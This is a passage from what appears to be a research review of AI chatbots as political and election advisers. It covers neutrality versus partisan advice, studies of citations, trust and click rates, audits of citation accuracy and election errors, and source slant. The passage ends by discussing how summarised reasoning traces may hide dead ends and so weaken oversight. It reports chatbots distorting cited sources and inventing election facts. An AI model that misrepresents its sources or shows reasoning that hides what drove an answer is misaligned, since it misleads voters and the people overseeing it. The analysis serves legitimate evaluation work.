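Stray and colleagues defend balance mainly because neutrality keeps both sides' trust, and they think one source that everyone trusts is better than rival sources for each side. They reject the idea that a neutral AI should avoid persuading anyone, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true neutrality is impossible and not always desirable, but still worth approximating.

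The main objection to balanced answers is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Interest groups can exploit this, as the tobacco industry did by spreading doubt about the science. The paper also cites evidence that a false claim can sway people even when a fact-check accompanies it, so adding a correction may not be enough. One PARETO participant made a moral version of the objection, writing of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

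Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions of value. An answer to "Do you favor carbon taxes?" should present two sides, while an answer to "Is climate change occurring?" need not. But arguments about carbon taxes soon rely on factual claims about warming and costs. The researchers expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future work.

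Deciding who counts as a side is harder. Stray and colleagues suggest one method that would guarantee representation to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size. If an answer has room for four positions, a quarter of the population is enough. Even a false belief qualifies if enough people hold it. Stray and colleagues accept this in most cases, because they think a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy itself. That is a reasonable argument for describing what the faction wants, but it only weakly supports presenting its factual errors as open questions.

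The alternative is an openly partisan adviser. Mia Taylor asked for progressive groups because she already knew her values and needed help applying them to dozens of contests. A balanced account of each race would have given her a lot of reading she didn't need. PARETO's one-sided answers also got the highest approval from the people who agreed with them. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, as long as widely trusted neutral systems also exist.

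An openly partisan adviser has to make its position clear. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots arguing from particular values could shift people's views on policy, and warns that users may mistake the chatbot's arguments for their own clarified opinions. It suggests labelling the values behind a claim, for example "Security frame" or "Equity frame", and letting users ask for the opposing case. PARETO's one-sided answers had no such labels, and GPT was told to state the arguments as facts. The low scores opponents gave those answers, 0.47 and 0.48, may therefore not apply to an adviser that states its side.

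## How do citations affect trust, and do people open them?

AI advisers often support their statements with links. Many users say they want links to check an answer, but a link can also make an answer look reliable to someone who never opens it. Researchers have tested both effects in experiments, mostly on factual questions, and have counted how often people click.

### Citations raise trust ratings a little

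Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested citations on a live chatbot in March 2024 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). They recruited 303 people through Prolific, who each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered each question in at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations were small numerals that showed the web address only when participants moved the mouse over them.

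Some participants got valid citations, which were pages Google returned when the researchers searched for the text of the answer. These pages were therefore on topic, but GPT-4 hadn't used them to write the answer. Other participants got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions, so someone who asked about the moon might have got a link about mortgages.

The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant.

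Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, for a net gain of only 0.13. Their direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations participants checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below answers without citations.

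The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants had to move the mouse over a citation to tell whether it was random or valid, and they did this for only about 10% of the answers with citations. If the whole penalty of 0.27 came from those answers, the ones with valid citations would have had to score about 2.7 points higher than the ones with random citations. That would put them above 10, the top of the scale. It seems more likely that the random group happened to contain less trusting people. The researchers assigned people to groups but analysed about 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes chance differences between the groups look more certain than they are.

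*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links raised trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its statements lowered trust, whether the confidence was high or low. A company that chose features by their effect on trust would therefore add links of any quality and drop the confidence highlighting.

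### Sources can help people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people accept the right answers, which trust ratings can't show. In August 2024, they gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" A fictional AI system called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants didn't know how often it was right.

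Theta's answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The explanation gave supporting details for the answer, but not necessarily the way a model reached it. The researchers prepared the material with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions answered correctly, if Theta is right 50% of the time | Questions answered correctly, if Theta is right 90% of the time |
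|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When an answer had no explanation, adding sources reduced overreliance by 10 points and increased acceptance of right answers. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

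The last column is a calculation from their results. It assumes that if Theta became more accurate, people would still accept right answers and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Sources alone give the best results when Theta is right half the time, but sources with an explanation do better once it is right more than about 57% of the time. Most current chatbots are probably more accurate than that on everyday factual questions. For political advice, leaving out the explanation would also make the answer much less useful.

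When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources made participants less likely to accept it, although most still did. But sources also raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave population figures that put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because the contradictions affected only three questions, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

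### Opening a source is not the same as checking it

Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked on sources. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

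Of the participants who opened a source, 63% still accepted the wrong answer. This is worrying because Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. Participants may have opened the wrong one of the three, skimmed it, or failed to find the relevant sentence. A quoted excerpt next to the claim would make the evidence easier to find, provided that the quotation is accurate and supports the claim.

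Kim and colleagues warn that poor-quality sources might not help and could even do harm. How far this result applies outside the experiment depends partly on how often real chatbots' citations support their claims.

### Citations on political questions

In 2025, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a small experiment on political questions that analysed responses from 66 Americans who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Each participant saw six screenshots of chatbot answers, one each on healthcare, the environment, gun laws, abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. ChatGPT-4o had written the answers from a liberal, moderate or conservative viewpoint, with either three citations or none. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot's performance (such as its competence) and morality (such as its honesty and good intentions).

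Citations had no significant effect on participants' trust in the chatbot's performance or morality, but the answer's political viewpoint did. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the chatbot's performance 0.55 points more and its morality 0.97 points more when the answer matched their politics than when it challenged them. Moderate answers had similar advantages over challenging ones, at 0.56 and 0.85 points. Stray and colleagues found much the same for approval of balanced answers.

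The experiment is too small to show that citations have no effect on political trust, and it could easily have missed an increase as small as the one Ding and colleagues found. Participants also couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only whether seeing citations impresses people. The researchers suggest that a citation won't persuade readers who distrust the source or whose beliefs are too strong. Either explanation is plausible. For example, a conservative who reads a liberal answer on gun laws may see a link to a gun-control group as further proof of bias.

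Ding and colleagues found that people rated their trust in answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than their trust in other answers. This doesn't contradict the smaller experiment, because participants in Ding's study chose and worded their own questions. The researchers suspect that people asked in ways that fitted what they already believed and got answers that agreed with them.

### Why the results differ

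These experiments mostly measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether citations help. An unopened citation is only a cue that the answer has a source, which users may take as a sign of care or authority. A wrong or invented link works as well as a good one in this case, since users haven't looked at it. Once users open a citation, they can use it as evidence for or against the answer.

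Kim and colleagues' participants described both uses. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. About 29, possibly including some of the same people, said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. One called missing links "a red flag". That suspicion is reasonable if good answers usually have links, but it also means a chatbot can gain trust by attaching links to bad answers.

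Whether citations reduce overreliance then depends on how many people open them. Suppose that an unopened citation makes people accept 5 more wrong answers in every 100, and an opened one makes them accept 40 fewer. If people open a quarter of the citations, the overall change is

0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 40 = −6.25,

so they accept about 6 fewer wrong answers. If they open 1%, the change is

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 40 = +4.55,

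so the same citations now do harm. The two effects cancel out when people open about 11%.

These numbers are invented, and there is less evidence for the harm they illustrate than for the benefit. Li and Aral provide the best evidence for the harm, but they measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who were offered sources but didn't open any accepted wrong answers about 76% of the time, compared with 80.5% for people who weren't offered any. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that unopened sources increased overreliance. However, the experiment used accurate sources and asked people to concentrate on finding the right answer, so it may have been a poor test for this effect.

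Opening the source also helps less when the question is contested. One reliable page can show that Theta's claim about Brazil is wrong, but no single voter guide could settle Mia Taylor's choice between Bass and Raman.

### How often people click

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, as they were in July 2025. The researchers asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate but didn't mention the references. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students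 are too few to compare the nine systems reliably, but they rarely clicked on references even though their task was to judge accuracy.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The participants made 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

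| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 16 people thinking aloud | Clicks on sources | 63.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Questions with sources where the person clicked on at least one | 25.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, 12 students using ChatGPT | Clicks on references | about 12% |
| Ding and colleagues, online experiment | Answers with citations where the person hovered over one | 9.8% |
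| Chapekis and colleagues, ordinary Google searches | Visits with a click on a cited source | about 1% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because each study counted something different and a hover takes less effort than a click. Still, people clicked most when a researcher had asked them to think aloud, and least during ordinary use. Experiments in which a quarter of people open the sources probably overstate how much citations help in daily life.

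The 1% figure has problems too. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, so some may have changed since participants saw them. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps to show more. But the study would have to have missed most of the clicks for the true rate to be anywhere near Kim and colleagues' 25.8%.

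People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when the page had an AI Overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without one. They ended their browsing session more often, after 26% of visits compared with 16%. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the person and the type of query, but this kind of data can't prove that the summaries caused them.

Someone who leaves without clicking may have found what they needed. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) calls this "good abandonment" and notes that both clicking and not clicking can mean different things. A voter checking when the polls close can reasonably read the summary and leave. It would be more worrying if voters did the same after reading a summary of a candidate's record, but Chapekis and colleagues don't report political searches separately. Voters who put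 real effort into their ballots may click more, as Rikki Powers did.

People also varied widely around these averages. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations hovered over at least one, and these people tended to rate the answers lower. It seems more likely that distrust led them to check than that checking reduced their trust, because people who hovered over a random citation didn't trust later answers any less. Links may therefore mainly serve people who already have doubts, and have little effect on the most trusting users.

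AI systems don't always read the pages they cite either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that two OpenAI models opened between 9% and 30% of the links in their research reports, depending on the model and the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 fetched the full page for at most 3.5%. The models also receive some text from the search results, so they may have seen the relevant passage without opening the page. But users shouldn't assume the AI has read all of a page it cites.

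### Asking the chatbot instead

A user with doubts can also question the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied this in 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections and took place no later than October 2025. The main analysis covered the 368,644 pairs in which the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it.

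A language model classified each qualifying reply as checking, challenging, or accepting. Checking replies ask for evidence or confirmation, challenging replies dispute the claim or offer a correction, and accepting replies carry on without visible doubt. For example, suppose a chatbot says that, according to the official estimate, a ballot measure will cost $300 per household. A user who replies "Where does the estimate say that?" is checking, one who replies "The estimate says $100" is challenging, and one who asks what renters would pay is accepting. Replies that both checked and challenged counted as challenging.

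Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers. This is much higher than the click rates, but it excludes answers that got no reply, which may be the ones people accepted most readily. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 89% of the replies it labeled as checking and 92% of those it labeled as challenging, but the researchers didn't measure how many such replies the model missed. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weaker test than opening a source, since the answer comes from the same system that made the claim.

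Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, much as clicking was among certain people. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin also compared how often answers appealed to an authority with how often they gave a link. Phrases that invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority appeared in 31.9% of qualifying answers, and explicit web addresses in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. In a small human check, only 67% of the phrases that the search program had flagged were real appeals to authority, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1.

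The exported conversations don't record clicks or what users looked up elsewhere. They have also lost some links, so the 1.33% is not the share of answers in which users saw one. Perplexity is built around citations, yet web addresses survive in only 0.5% of its answers in the data. The ChatGPT and Gemini exports lack a separate field for sources like those in Perplexity's and Grok's. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 143,249 answers from AI search engines to questions about home internet service in the United States and counted 396,188 citations, nearly three per answer. Those were shopping questions put to systems that search the web, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary chats, but it does suggest that 1.33% is far too low.

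The finding about language is more reliable. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely to include a web address than answers that didn't. For example, "Nonpartisan analysts expect the measure to raise rents" sounds like source attribution, but it doesn't name any analysts a voter could look up.

Users questioned answers with links more often. When an answer contained a web address, users were 1.73 times as likely to check it rather than accept it, and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it rather than accept it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if links simply made people less careful. But chatbots may be more likely to provide links when a topic is disputed or the user has already expressed doubts, so the links may not have prompted the questions.

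### Can other people do the checking?

Defenders of citations can reply that it doesn't matter if most users never open them. Few people read the footnotes in a history book, but historians who do can expose a careless author. Similarly, if journalists and researchers open a chatbot's links and publish what they find, the developer has a reason to improve the citations, which also benefits users who never open them.

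There is some evidence that citations help people other than the user check AI answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin cite, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for submitting judicial decisions that an AI had invented. The opposing side and the judge can look up a citation to a specific case. Because chatbots named their sources, NewsGuard could report that they were citing partisan sites as local news. Ouyang and Narechania examined 1,517 references and found clear differences in quality between the nine systems, which no single user would have noticed.

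Users who see only a chatbot's finished answer can't compare the pages it cited with the pages it found, but researchers with access to search records can. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) made this comparison for real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages it found. About 95% of the addresses it cited were among its search results, which leaves open where the rest came from.

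But an audit usually examines a sample of answers, which may not include the one a voter relies on, and an audit published after the election is too late to help her. If 10,000 people read the same AI Overview and 1% click on a source, about 100 people have a chance to notice a mistake. Taylor's answer was written for her ballot and her politics, and nobody else would have seen it if she hadn't spoken to a reporter. At that click rate, a mistake in a private answer will nearly always go unnoticed.

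Audits can still help such a voter indirectly by showing how much to trust a system's citations in general. But the results have to reach ordinary users, and system cards mostly don't reach them. People who trust links without knowing a system's record will trust a chatbot with careless citations as much as one with careful citations.

The reply gives good reason to require citations and to keep them in exported conversations, where auditors can find them, but little reason to treat the extra trust they produce as a benefit. Biswas and Lin also warn auditors to count appeals to authority separately from sources that someone can inspect. Otherwise, a developer could improve its transparency score by having its chatbot mention experts more often.

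## Do the cited sources support what the AI says?

People who opened a source in Kim and colleagues' experiment found a real and relevant page, but users of ordinary chatbots get whatever links the system produces. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of these links, and the most common fault was that the page was real but didn't support the sentence that cited it.

### Citation recall and precision

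Researchers usually measure how well citations support individual claims with two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim next to them. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced both scores for AI search.

Suppose an answer about a ballot measure makes 10 claims and has 12 citations. The citations fully support 6 of the claims, and 9 of the citations support the claim next to them:

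recall = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

precision = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

(Nine good citations cover only six claims because some claims have more than one.)

An answer can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. If it cited a source for only one of its 10 claims, but cited it correctly, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. If it attached a dozen links to every claim and few of them supported it, recall could be high and precision very low. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate the harmonic mean of the two, which is 67% in the earlier example (2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35).

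Liu and colleagues had people check answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat gave in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less useful.

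### What the two scores miss

Suppose the AI says the measure would cost $300 per household and links to the city's estimate. The citation could mislead a voter in four ways. The estimate may not exist. It may exist but give the cost as $100. It may have been $300 in March, before the city revised it in August. Or $300 may be correct, but the AI cites only facts that count against the measure and leaves out what the money would buy.

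Recall and precision catch invented and misreported sources, but not outdated sources or one-sided selection, because in those cases each page does support the claim next to it. They also don't measure whether the source is true, so a citation to a website that contains misinformation can have perfect precision. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation of AI-generated voter guides, in which some chatbots repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites.

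### Invented and misreported sources

Chatbots that search the web now rarely invent sources. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), chatbots invented 1% to 2% of the web addresses they cited, both in conversations donated by users and in tests of models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Dead links are more common. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations were dead links, depending on the model. One pointed to a US government climate report whose website had closed months earlier. A user who clicks a dead link can't easily tell whether the page ever existed.

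Misreported sources are a much bigger problem. Seo and colleagues asked ten models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, but the researchers didn't choose them to represent political advice. They used GPT-4o mini to compare 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages, and its labels agreed well with those of human checkers. It labelled 30.6% of the citations as distorting their source. Most citations were either fully supported by the cited page or not supported at all.

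The researchers also rated whether each type of source suited the subject, since a personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. About 27% of citations were unsuitable. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source in only 8.0% of its citations but distorted the source in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A user who glanced at the names of the websites would probably trust GPT-5's citations more, although GPT-5 was over three times as likely to distort the source.

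Models from the same company had similar results, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. A model that reasons before answering can do better, at least at Perplexity, whose reasoning model distorted 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for its standard model.

Other tests have produced very different scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, to 94% for Claude with search. *O-Researcher* (2026) reports a citation precision of only 33% for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research on a different benchmark. Differences this large probably come mostly from the questions and scoring rules, so a single score is of little use in judging a system unless competing systems were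 tested on the same benchmark.

Recall can also be low either because the chatbot found support for a claim but didn't cite it, or because it found no support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* split answers into separate claims and looked for support for each. Depending on the system, 14% to 53% of claims had support only on pages that the chatbot had found but never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support on any page it had found. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The user sees a claim without a good citation in both cases, but has more reason to doubt it if the chatbot found no support.

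### Do chatbots that cite more get more right?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from 9 to 22 February 2026. The researchers took the questions from each day's BBC News stories in six languages and told the systems to cite any sources they used.

| | Answers with a citation | Answers correct |
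|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but came third for accuracy, while GPT-5 came second for citations and fifth for accuracy. The rank correlation between the two columns was 0.31, not statistically significant (p = 0.54). Six systems are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the table gives no reason to choose a chatbot because it cites more often.

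The accuracy figures are also inflated. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day test, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

Comparing chatbots with each other can hide a link between citations and accuracy within each one. An answer without citations may mean that the chatbot didn't search. On recent news, accuracy was 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it. So a missing citation can be a useful warning, even though adding more citations doesn't make an answer better.

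In 33% of the errors, the answer came from a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models gave the 10% to 12% found in English-language sources. A link to one of those sources would have supported the answer, even though it didn't match the BBC Hindi article the question was about. Similarly, a voter who asks about a city's budget could get an accurate figure for the county's.

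### Audits of election answers

Several groups have tested chatbots on elections since the autumn of 2025. States United's *AI and Elections* covers voting procedures and candidates in US states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports tests on voting rules for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In the UK, the think tank Demos asked chatbots about three Scottish constituencies for *Electoral Hallucinations*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of tests by the consultancy Dewey Square Group.

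| Audit | Date | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, round 1 | Sept–Oct 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Voting and candidates, six states | Errors in 8.2% (ChatGPT) and 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, round 2 | Jan–Feb 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Voting and candidates, three states | Errors in 0% |
| Demos | March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok, Replika | Scottish election | Errors in 34.1% |
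| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | Voting rules, ten states, in English | 12% inaccurate or outdated, 16% incomplete |
| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Google AI Mode, Google AI Overviews, Perplexity | Voting logistics | 13.9% inaccurate or outdated |

The 0% in the second States United round is less impressive than it looks. In early February, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links, which contain no claims and so can't contain factual errors. Of the 402 responses collected, all 79 from one of the two Google set-ups and many from the other were lists of this kind. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing, though the second round covered only three states instead of six.

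ChatGPT's answers were often incomplete even when they contained no errors. It left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Most of these omissions involved Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and filings still open. If an answer names four of nine candidates and cites a good source for each, its citation recall and precision are both 100%, but a voter who relies on it won't learn about the other five.

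Demos probably found more errors because it asked about local contests, where a chatbot has less to draw on. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* reports that the test put about 75 questions to each service on a single day, 27 March. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* lists mistakes including a wrong election date, an invented candidate and a made-up expenses scandal. The average also includes Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would choose for election questions. But ChatGPT did badly too. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports errors in 46.2% of its answers and in 9.0% of Grok's, the lowest rate.

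These rankings don't carry over to other tests. In ISD's audit, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The other four models, including Grok, scored between 61% and 66%. ISD chose states whose rules had changed or were in dispute, so its figures are not estimates for the whole country. It also asked each question only once in each language and queried every model except Meta's Muse Spark through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use.

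### Old rules with good sources

ISD's audit provides the best evidence on outdated information. In Arizona, when officials can't verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day. That had been the rule, but for 2026 the limit was five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November, and a voter who followed the old rule could have tried to confirm their signature two days late. A link to the old law would have fully supported the wrong deadline.

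Every model gave the outdated answer, in English or Spanish, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A court had ruled against this in 2025.

De la Fuente and colleagues think the models have the same problem in Arizona because current information is hard to find there. They advise election officials to remove old pages and documents from their websites. A link to a government site is good evidence of who wrote the information, but users still need to check the date.

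The number and type of sources made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, although government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, and Gemini cited about three times as many sources. Answers with no citations did much worse, and only a third were complete. As in the news test, this is probably because the models didn't search.

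All the models were less accurate in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mostly because the Spanish answers left out details such as deadlines. The mix of sources was about the same in both languages, so a Spanish speaker who looked at the links would have had no sign that the answer was worse.

### How accurate citations can add up to a slanted answer

Suppose a voter asks about rent control, and supporters and opponents would each name a different five facts as the most important. If the answer includes four of the supporters' facts and one of the opponents', and cites an accurate, current source for each, its citation recall and precision are both 100%. But the voter has read most of one case and little of the other. Opening the links won't reveal this, because the missing facts are on pages the answer doesn't cite.

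Researchers have mostly looked for slant more simply, by rating the outlets that chatbots cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 26.3% of Google's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%, and centrist outlets received nearly all the rest.

A system that selected sources only for quality could produce the same pattern, because most of the frequently cited outlets also had high quality ratings. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the companies favour the left. A conservative might reply that the ratings are biased, and users disagree about which sources deserve trust.

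The direction isn't the same everywhere, either. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports an Icelandic test of an AI information service in which 57% of the references to surveyed news outlets went to ones with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

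Some outlets are missing from AI citations for legal or commercial reasons. Suzgun and colleagues tested AI systems on questions that all came from BBC stories. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, and the researchers think companies that respect the restrictions cite it less. A company that respects such restrictions can therefore change the range of views in its answers without intending any political effect.

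When reputable publishers block AI systems, less reliable ones gain influence. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from the newsletter Anchor Change, reports that about 15% of the chatbot answers in Forum AI's news study cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, as did 35% of those on foreign policy. (The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts.) Claude cited China's Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has. That answer may well have been correct, but on a question about Taiwan, the same outlet could provide accurate quotations and still quote only one government.

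ISD found no tendency to cite partisan sources. On questions about voting rules, 60% of citations went to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits. NewsGuard found that 48% of election answers cited a partisan site posing as local news. Both findings can be true because ISD counted citations, while NewsGuard counted answers. For example, if one in twelve citations is partisan, each answer has eight citations, and the partisan ones are spread at random, about half of the answers will contain at least one.

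An outlet's political leaning is also only a rough guide to an answer's slant. A left-leaning newspaper can report a vote that helps a conservative candidate, and a list of sources split evenly between left and right can omit the most important fact. To measure slant directly, auditors would have to ask both sides which facts they expect to see, as in the rent control example, and count how many the answer includes.

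## Does seeing the AI's reasoning help people judge its advice?

An answer can cite accurate pages and still leave out most of one side's case. The links won't show what is missing, but the AI's reasoning might. In Mia Taylor's case, the reasoning could have shown whether Claude recommended Bass because of a poll, because Bass was the incumbent, or because Taylor had asked for progressive sources. This would help only if the displayed reasoning reflected what led to the answer and Taylor could spot a mistake in it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately, and mostly on exam questions.

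### What users see

Users of the main chatbots rarely see the raw reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* confirms this for Claude. As of November 2026, no setting returns the raw trace, and a different model writes the summary. For recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's developer interface leaves out even the summary by default, so a voter guide built on one of them would show no reasoning unless the company behind it turned the summary on.

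In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the later Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, still show their reasoning traces. The software developer Armin Ronacher finds these traces long and often confusing, and thinks this is a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. *ReTrace* (2025) tests whether interactive diagrams make them easier to follow.

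A summary is easier to read, but it may leave out what a careful reader most needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove hesitation, dead ends and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, a trace with three reversals on whether Bass is safe could be reduced to "Bass is the stronger choice." They did not test how often summaries do this.

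A user can also ask "why Bass?" and get an explanation written after the answer. Asking Claude to include its internal reasoning in the answer may not work, because Anthropic says several recent models might refuse to do so.

### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

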